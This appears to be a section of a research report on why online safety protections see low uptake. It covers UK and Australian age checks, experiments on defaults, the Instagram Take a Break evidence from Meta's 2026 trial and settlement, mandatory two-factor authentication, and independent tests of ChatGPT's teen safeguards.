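Four of the social media services predicted age from behaviour, as ChatGPT does. Ofcom compared the number of users given child protections with its own estimates of how many children used these services. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, which suggests that they had missed many children. Part of the gap may be because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services' figures generally did not.

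Of the people whose ages they had checked, the dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. This could mean that the checks worked very well, or that the services rarely found the minors who had got through. The second explanation is possible because 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the new British rules on age checks took effect. However, the December figure comes from only 118 teenagers.

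Many services relied on laboratory tests of their age-check technology. Fewer could show how it performed with real users, who may have poor cameras or bad lighting. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom data on how many appeals they had upheld. On some services, a person who failed a check could only retry the same method.

### Completion and avoidance in Britain and Australia

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Thirty-two services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December, up from 3 million in the previous six months. This figure leaves out people who started a check and gave up, so it can't be used to work out a completion rate.

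Most children seem to complete the checks without difficulty. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) draws on the organisation's 2025 survey of children aged 9 to 16, conducted soon after the rules took effect. About nine in ten said face scans (89%), uploading an identity document (88%) and using a separate app (88%) were easy. Just under half (46%) thought the checks were easy to get around, and 17% thought this was difficult.

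Adults sometimes give up on age checks. One pornography company dropped digital identity apps after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. The Independent reported that Pornhub's visitors fell by 31% between July and August 2025, and Ofcom suggested that people had been unwilling or unable to complete the check. Daily visits across about 21,000 adult sites have fallen by roughly a third since the checks began.

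That fall isn't an abandonment rate, because it includes children whom the checks were meant to stop, adults who refused, adults who had no suitable proof, and people who chose to watch less pornography. It may also include people who still visited but used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, but this doesn't show how many were avoiding age checks.

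Some people moved to sites without checks. Ofcom tracked 17 such sites and found that ten gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. A person who moves may end up less protected than before, since a site that ignores the law on age checks may ignore other rules too.

Survey estimates of how many children avoid age checks differ, largely because the surveys measure different things. Internet Matters found that 32% of children had got past a check, including 13% who had entered a false date of birth and 9% who had used someone else's login. Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds about stronger checks, such as face scans and identity documents, and only 5% said they had got around one in the past year. Both figures rely on children admitting that they avoided a check.

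The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a false date of birth is not a failure of age checks. The association represents companies that sell the checks, but it is right about the technology, since a face scan that was never used can't have failed. For a parent, though, the result is the same as if a check had failed, because a child has still reached something meant for adults.

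Australia began requiring major social media platforms to keep out under-16s in December 2025. *Age Verification Failures* (2026), a blog post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, says the checks were heading to court by October 2026 after reportedly failing. It warns that face scans can be wrong by a year or more and that adults who look young may have to show identity documents. A court case alone would not show how many adults had to do so.

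An age limit of 16 is also harder to check than one of 18. Ofcom notes that credit card checks don't work for 16- and 17-year-olds. A small error in a face scan can also confuse a 15-year-old with someone old enough to be allowed in. Britain will face the same difficulty if its planned restrictions for under-16s take effect in 2027.

### Which barriers carry over

Distrust is the reason that most clearly carries over to age checks. Ofcom surveyed people who watched pornography online and planned to continue. Among those who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% had at least one concern about personal data. In a smaller set of interviews about media use in general, almost everyone supported stricter age checks in principle, but many worried about security, including one person who said, "There's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website."

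People who completed the checks may have had the same worries, so the 96% is not evidence that distrust predicts refusal. People's choices of method are better evidence. On the pornography services, face scans made up 68% of completed checks and digital identity apps only 2%. One provider offered five methods but no face scan, and 55% of its checks used an email address to estimate age. People may prefer to give a detail they have already given to many other companies, though speed could also explain the choice.

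The chat platform Discord gave people a concrete reason to distrust age checks. In 2025, about 70,000 users who had appealed decisions about their age may have had photos of their identity documents exposed through an outside contractor that used the photos to review the appeals. Discord later apologised over a separate dispute involving Persona, the company OpenAI uses, and delayed its worldwide age checks, according to a news summary alongside Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*.

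A **lack of documents** matters most when a selfie is not enough. Persona accepts passports, residency permits, employment authorisation cards and other identification, although the list varies by country. An undocumented migrant with a valid foreign passport might therefore pass. A person whose documents were stolen in a shelter would have to rely on the selfie, and she could have no way to prove her age in Italy, where Persona may require a document as well. Internet Matters points out that people may also lack a smartphone, a mobile contract, a bank account or a stable internet connection, which rules out several alternatives to a document.

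A young-looking adult may have more need of a document because the selfie check is more likely to fail. Someone whose appearance has changed since their document photo, such as a transgender woman who has transitioned, could have trouble getting a selfie to match it. More effort or motivation would not solve either problem, just as it would not have helped users whose Sudanese phone numbers the 2FA system rejected.

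**Loss of anonymity** affects people who may have valid documents. A dissident who uses ChatGPT under a false name would have to show her face, and perhaps her real name, to a company that knows which account she wants to verify. Persona's seven-day limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. She could reasonably trust both OpenAI and Persona and still fear that a hacker or a court would get the images before they are deleted. OpenAI lets users cover the document number, but the name, date of birth and photo must be visible.

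An adult whom OpenAI classes as a probable minor can avoid verification by accepting the teen version, an option that visitors to a pornography site don't have. The British figures may therefore overstate how many people would leave a chatbot after an age check, and they don't measure how many would stay with a version that suits them badly. OpenAI could measure this by counting how many adults start verification, finish it, leave, or remain in the teen version. It would need an anonymous survey to include adults who never try to verify, since its records would list them as probable minors.

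### The case for checks, and who bears the errors

The best argument for age checks is that they can protect children whose parents have never opened a settings menu. Ofcom tracked the devices of five children who visited pornography sites both before and after the new rules. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. In a larger group of 8- to 14-year-olds, 8% visited a pornography site during a month. Half of those visited only sites with checks, and most visits lasted less than 10 seconds, so some children were probably turning back at the check.

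Others kept looking, including a 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub before the rules and visited 25 pornography sites afterwards. Checks have also done little so far to change what children see more widely. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% before the rules and 73% a few months after. Flaws in age checks can't explain all of this exposure, because a service that knows a user is 12 still has to recognise harmful content and keep it out of her feed.

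Parents mostly support checks but don't always want them applied to their own children. Internet Matters found that 80% agreed adults should prove their age more often if this helped children get suitable content. In its earlier survey, 26% had let their child get around a check, including 17% who had actively helped. They said they did so only when they thought the activity was safe. A parent may know that a game is harmless for her son, but an age check can't take that into account.

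Errors mainly harm users. A missed minor goes without protection, and a wrongly flagged adult must give up time, personal data or part of the service. Companies that buy checks from a supplier typically pay about six pence each, although pornography sites have also lost visitors and advertising income. British regulators have fined companies for weak or missing checks, including Reddit, which was fined £14.5 million. A company that fears such a fine has good reason to choose the more cautious system in the invented example, especially if most of the extra 45 adults it flags take a selfie and carry on.

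For most of those adults, taking a selfie is a small burden in exchange for protecting five more children. The check is much harder to justify for someone who can't pass it or would be in danger if her identity leaked, so a fair system would need an appeal process that doesn't require a face scan or document. Internet Matters wants services to report how often they misjudge adults and children, how many people appeal, and how the checks affect different groups. An overall error rate could hide large differences between groups. The 45 wrongly flagged adults in the original example could be 16 of 800 people over 20 (2%) and 29 of 100 people aged 18 to 20 (29%).

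## Settings that are on by default or required

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager gets the teen protections without knowing about them, wanting them or setting them up. In the stage formula, such a protection skips every step except the last. This suggests a rival explanation for low uptake, in which uptake depends almost entirely on the default, and people's distrust, their fears and the settings' drawbacks matter little.

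### What experiments on defaults found

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, reports a pooled analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, and the higher estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. An effect of 0.68 is roughly the difference between 37% of people choosing an option and 63% choosing it.

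The results varied widely. Most of the studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was preselected. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the preselected option as a recommendation or as the status quo. People who distrust a company may not take its preselected option as good advice, so distrust could weaken a default as well as discourage people from opting in.

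*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an experiment on organ donation. When participants were donors unless they objected, 82% chose to donate. When they were non-donors by default and had to opt in, 42% did. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected, and 79% chose to donate. Most participants were apparently willing to be donors, including many in the opt-in group who did not sign up.

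In the paper's four experiments, defaults made a clear difference when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. A reporter who has spent a month considering a restricted mode may therefore make much the same decision whether it starts on or off, but someone who never opens the settings menu will keep whatever the developer chose.

### Two Instagram tools that few teenagers turned on

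The most detailed evidence from a real product came out in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. They accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook children and of misleading the public about the dangers. Part of the case concerned two optional tools. Take a Break, launched in 2021, suggested that teenagers pause after a set time on Instagram. Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silenced notifications at night.

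SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that internal documents shown to the jury put uptake at 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode. Meta had published a much more flattering figure on 7 December 2021, the day before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. A blog post under his name said that "more than 90 per cent" of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on.

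Both figures can be true because the 90% covers only the few who had turned the reminders on, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few that was and that parents had no way of knowing at the time.

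George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team had asked to turn a protective setting on by default for younger teenagers, but managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how often and how long people use Meta's products. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) links this testimony to Take a Break, while SBS links the refusal to Quiet Mode. Volichenko also said that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app.

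Two other witnesses supported parts of his account. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that Meta "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the tools were off by default. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, called Take a Break "a feature that's designed to fail".

Mosseri agreed that the early figure was disappointing but said use had "significantly improved" since then. Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers in late 2024, and he argued that this made the low early uptake "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta made the change only after the states sued it in 2023.

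Mosseri's reply supports the rival explanation, since changing the default seems to have raised use of the tool in a way that three years of offering it had not. But press reports of his testimony give no later percentage, and the meaning of "use" had also changed. In 2021 it meant that a teenager had set a reminder, while by 2025 it could mean only that a reminder had appeared on the screen. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* notes that a teenager could swipe the reminder away.

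The average effect in the experiments is also too small to explain a jump from 1.8% to nearly everyone. A shift of 0.68 standard deviations would raise 1.8% to only about 6% to 8%, depending on the conversion method. The gap likely exists because the experiments showed every participant the choice, whereas many teenagers had probably never seen the Take a Break setting. In a real product, a default also removes the need to find a setting and set it up. Defaults are powerful partly because those barriers exist, so the two are not really competing explanations.

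Quiet Mode and Take a Break were both opt-in, so the default can't explain why uptake of Quiet Mode was almost five times that of Take a Break. Perhaps teenagers preferred undisturbed sleep to an interruption while scrolling. The two figures may also come from different dates.

### When teenagers can't leave the default

In 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically limit what teenagers see and who can contact them. According to Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025), 97% of users aged 13 to 15 were "electing to remain" in these protections in April 2025, when at least 54 million Teen Accounts were active.

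"Electing" overstates how much choice these users had, because those under 16 need a parent's approval to change the settings. A 14-year-old who dislikes the settings but doesn't want to ask her mother counts among the 97%. The figure therefore combines the effect of the default with the difficulty of getting permission.

Meta's figure for September 2025, which also covers older teenagers, shows that more than nine in ten active teen accounts kept the protections meant to reduce unwanted content. Because 16- and 17-year-olds could generally loosen their settings themselves then, this is better evidence that people leave defaults alone. Meta gave a similar figure in June 2026 for a newer content setting, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* (2026), but by then anyone under 18 needed a parent's permission to leave that setting. Neither figure includes teenagers who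 passed as adults.

Staying in a protected account also doesn't guarantee protection. TIME covered a report that found harmful content and unwanted messages in Instagram's Teen Accounts. Meta rejected the criticism and said teenagers in these accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

The Oakland case settled before the jury reached a verdict. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years and change its products (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The judge approved the agreement the same day and gave Meta six months to make the changes (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

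Under the settlement, users under 18 get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and no access between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these limits, according to California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also impose pauses during continuous use, as Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) explains. The break has therefore gone from optional to compulsory in about five years:

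| Version | If the teenager does nothing | How to avoid the break | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break, 2021 | No reminder | Leave the setting off | 1.8% at one point |
| Take a Break, late 2024 | A reminder appears | Swipe it away | "Significantly improved", but no figure reported |
| Pauses under the settlement | Use stops after 15, 60 and 90 minutes | Open another app or account | No figure yet |

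ChatGPT's break reminder resembles the 2024 version. An independent auditor will assess how well Meta's new measures work, and the results could eventually show whether a compulsory pause works better than a reminder.

### Compulsory protection for adults

Some organisations that work with at-risk adults have required protection for years. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists coordinated the investigation of the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore finance. Nearly 400 journalists took part and kept it secret, though many had little experience of secure technology. Mader and colleagues attribute the secrecy to strong defaults, including PGP encryption for all communication, along with good human support and a sense of community.

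The journalists used PGP even though it is notoriously awkward, so complexity doesn't always stop people from using a security tool. But they had a strong reason to put up with it, since it gave them access to a major story, and they had someone to ask when it went wrong. A freelance reporter whose chatbot suddenly required encryption keys would have neither that incentive nor that help. It is also impossible to tell from one successful investigation how much was due to the rule and how much to the support.

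Technology companies have applied similar rules to far more people. In 2021, Google began automatically turning on two-factor authentication for many accounts. Facebook made it compulsory for many people in Facebook Protect, a programme for users such as journalists, human rights defenders and political candidates. In 2023, GitHub, where programmers share code, began requiring it for people who contribute code.

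Once a company requires a protection, uptake is a very poor measure of how people coped with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 account holders already use 2FA. The company then requires it, 570 more people comply and 30 lose their accounts. Uptake among the remaining 970 is 100%, but that figure leaves out the 30 people who most needed help. They could easily include the person in a shelter whose phone was stolen. The lockouts at Brigham Young University show that people get locked out even where an IT desk can help.

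Many people who don't use 2FA would object to such a rule. *Who Would Bob Blame?* (Peck, Coman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 237 US adults who used Gmail but not 2FA. They read about Bob, who ignored an email from Google recommending 2FA. Attackers then stole login details from Google's servers and took over Bob's email account.

When asked whom Bob would blame, respondents could name more than one party. Of those who gave a usable answer, 62% named Google, 40% named Bob himself and 30% named the hackers. Yet 80.6% agreed that Google had been right not to force him to use 2FA, and 72% disagreed that it should have turned the feature on automatically. The usual explanation was that the choice was Bob's. About 6% thought Google should have forced him to use 2FA for his own good.

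These views can be partly reconciled. In the story, attackers broke into Google's own servers, so a person could reasonably expect Google to secure its servers and still want to decide how to log in. The researchers also recruited only people without 2FA, who are probably more opposed to mandatory 2FA than people who already use it. Participants objected less to mandatory 2FA when Bob's employer had provided the account, which fits people's greater acceptance of rules at work.

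The participants' explanations for Bob's refusal included most of the familiar barriers. About half (53%) mentioned effort, 31% thought he didn't need extra protection, and 29% thought he didn't know what would happen if he turned it on. Requiring the protection would make Bob's reluctance irrelevant, but it wouldn't help one participant who lived where phone reception was too weak to rely on text messages.

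### Protections that are on but don't work

High uptake does little good if the protection rarely works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers are in serious danger. A crisis alert that is on by default covers 950 of them but works in only 10% of cases, so it helps 95. An opt-in alert covers only 100 but works in 90% of cases, so it helps 90, almost as many.

In July and early August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested how ChatGPT treated teenagers. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the institute repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. The teen protections were on in the second round, so those results can't reflect a failure to turn them on.

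Some protections held up, such as ChatGPT's refusal to engage in explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health cases where the testers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most serious harms. The institute found that some protections had worsened, and it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

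A test of ChatGPT with 450 prompts about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide triggered only two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Both alerts involved accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations, and neither account triggered another when such conversations continued.

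The alerts' success rate can't be calculated as 2 ÷ 251, or less than 1%, because a teenager's message can justify giving a helpline number without justifying an alert to a parent, and one alert could cover a whole series of prompts. But the newly linked accounts produced no alerts at all, which is hard to reconcile with what a parent would expect, since some of those conversations lasted up to an hour.

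OpenAI disputed the findings, arguing that much of the testing took place before it had fully launched its family controls. It also said that linking accounts could take several hours because it first checks the parent's identity. Once the link is active, it said, alerts go out in under an hour. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert.

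The first objection matters little for the results from after the launch, since the earlier tests were there for comparison. The second is more serious because "several hours" could mean more than three. The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history, while OpenAI points to the delay. Testers could check both explanations by linking new accounts and waiting a week before starting a sensitive conversation. If alerts arrived, the delay would probably explain why none came before, but if they didn't, the institute's explanation would look much stronger.

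The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says it keeps full editorial control. That funding could encourage it to be lenient, though there is little sign of leniency in this verdict. A campaigning organisation may also gain attention from an alarming result. Having someone else repeat the test would be the most useful safeguard against either bias.

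### Barriers that return after the default is set

A default removes the steps before a protection starts working. It doesn't remove people's reasons for not wanting the protection, and they can act on those reasons in other ways:

| What people do | Example | What the developer's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off for the moment | A teenager deletes the "@study" prefix that starts ChatGPT's Study Mode | The parent's schedule is still set |
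| Ignore it | A teenager swipes away a reminder to take a break | The reminder is on |
| Leave | A teenager reaches Instagram's daily limit and opens another app | The limit worked |
| Use another account | A 13-year-old registers as an adult | One more adult user |
| Rely on it too much | A parent stops asking how her son is | The alerts are on |

People **switch off** a protection because of its drawbacks, and those who never chose it have less patience for them. The Study Mode example is a milder version of this problem, because ChatGPT also offers a "Show me the answer" option that lets a pupil in a hurry skip the tutoring without changing a parent's settings.

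People leave a service because its protections are a burden, but also out of distrust and fear. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to receive alerts can talk to a different chatbot. Meta (2026) similarly argues that its new time limits will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The company benefits if its rivals face the same restrictions, but it is right that a limit on one app can't stop a teenager from opening another. The settlement takes this into account by making about 30% of the money depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying a matching amount.

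The easiest way for minors to avoid the protections is to open a new account with a false date of birth, because age prediction may never correct it. Accounts that the institute registered as adult stayed in the adult version over many days of use, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

**False confidence** is similar to the awareness barrier, but the parent overestimates the protection instead of overlooking it. A developer could reduce the problem by telling parents which situations trigger an alert and how often the system misses them.

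### Who should set the default

Every setting has a default, so a developer who makes a protection opt-in is still making a choice. If a chatbot trains on people's conversations by default, the developer has decided for everyone who never opens the settings menu. The objection to protective defaults is that the developer is also deciding for people it knows very little about. GPT-4o users raised a similar objection when OpenAI switched models during sensitive conversations without asking them.

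The seriousness of that objection depends on what the setting does. Turning off training on chats by default would take nothing away from most users, and anyone who wanted to contribute their chats could turn it back on. Turning on Lockdown Mode for everyone would remove live web browsing from a very large number of people to protect a small minority. Alerts raise a different problem because they send information about one person to another. A default that helps most teenagers could endanger a gay teenager whose parents are hostile, and he might have to ask those same parents for an exception.

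Easy set-up can also create danger. OpenAI defended its slow linking process by asking what would happen if it connected a teenager to "the wrong parent — or even worse, a bad actor". An abusive adult could use a fast, automatic link to control a child's account, so the slow process protects children even though it makes uptake harder.

*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* examines what makes a default legitimate, including whether its designer discloses the reason for it, and whether meeting these conditions makes the default less effective. Disclosure might weaken a default if it leads people to think for longer, since the experiments on decision time found that defaults then have less influence. But if a default works only when people don't think about it, some of them probably don't want the protection.

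A developer could preselect nothing and ask people to choose. The organ donation experiment suggests that this can work nearly as well as an opt-out default when most people already favour the protection. Asking would suit the training switch, because people can answer a clear yes-or-no question in seconds. It would work less well for Lockdown Mode, because new users can't yet know which functions they will miss. It would also be a poor way to protect children from something they want.

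Commercial interests can also influence the choice. According to Ortutay and Chan, Béjar told the Oakland jury that Meta put profit ahead of safety because it earns nothing from people who stop using its products. Meta disagrees, and points out in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that it made all teen accounts private by default and let parents limit time on Instagram, although such restrictions "may hurt our bottom line". Both claims can be partly true, because a company may accept some costly protections and refuse others.

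AI developers don't all earn money the way Instagram does, so Volichenko's testimony can't show how they choose their defaults. But a developer's commercial interests could help predict which protections it leaves for users to find. Conversations are useful for training, so a developer gets less data if it keeps them out of training by default. Age prediction, which OpenAI turned on for everyone, may reduce the company's legal risk.

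The settlement forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. To avoid the problem that Take a Break created, AI developers could publish how many intended users have a protection on, how many turned it off, and how often it works, rather than only the share of users who kept it on after turning it on.
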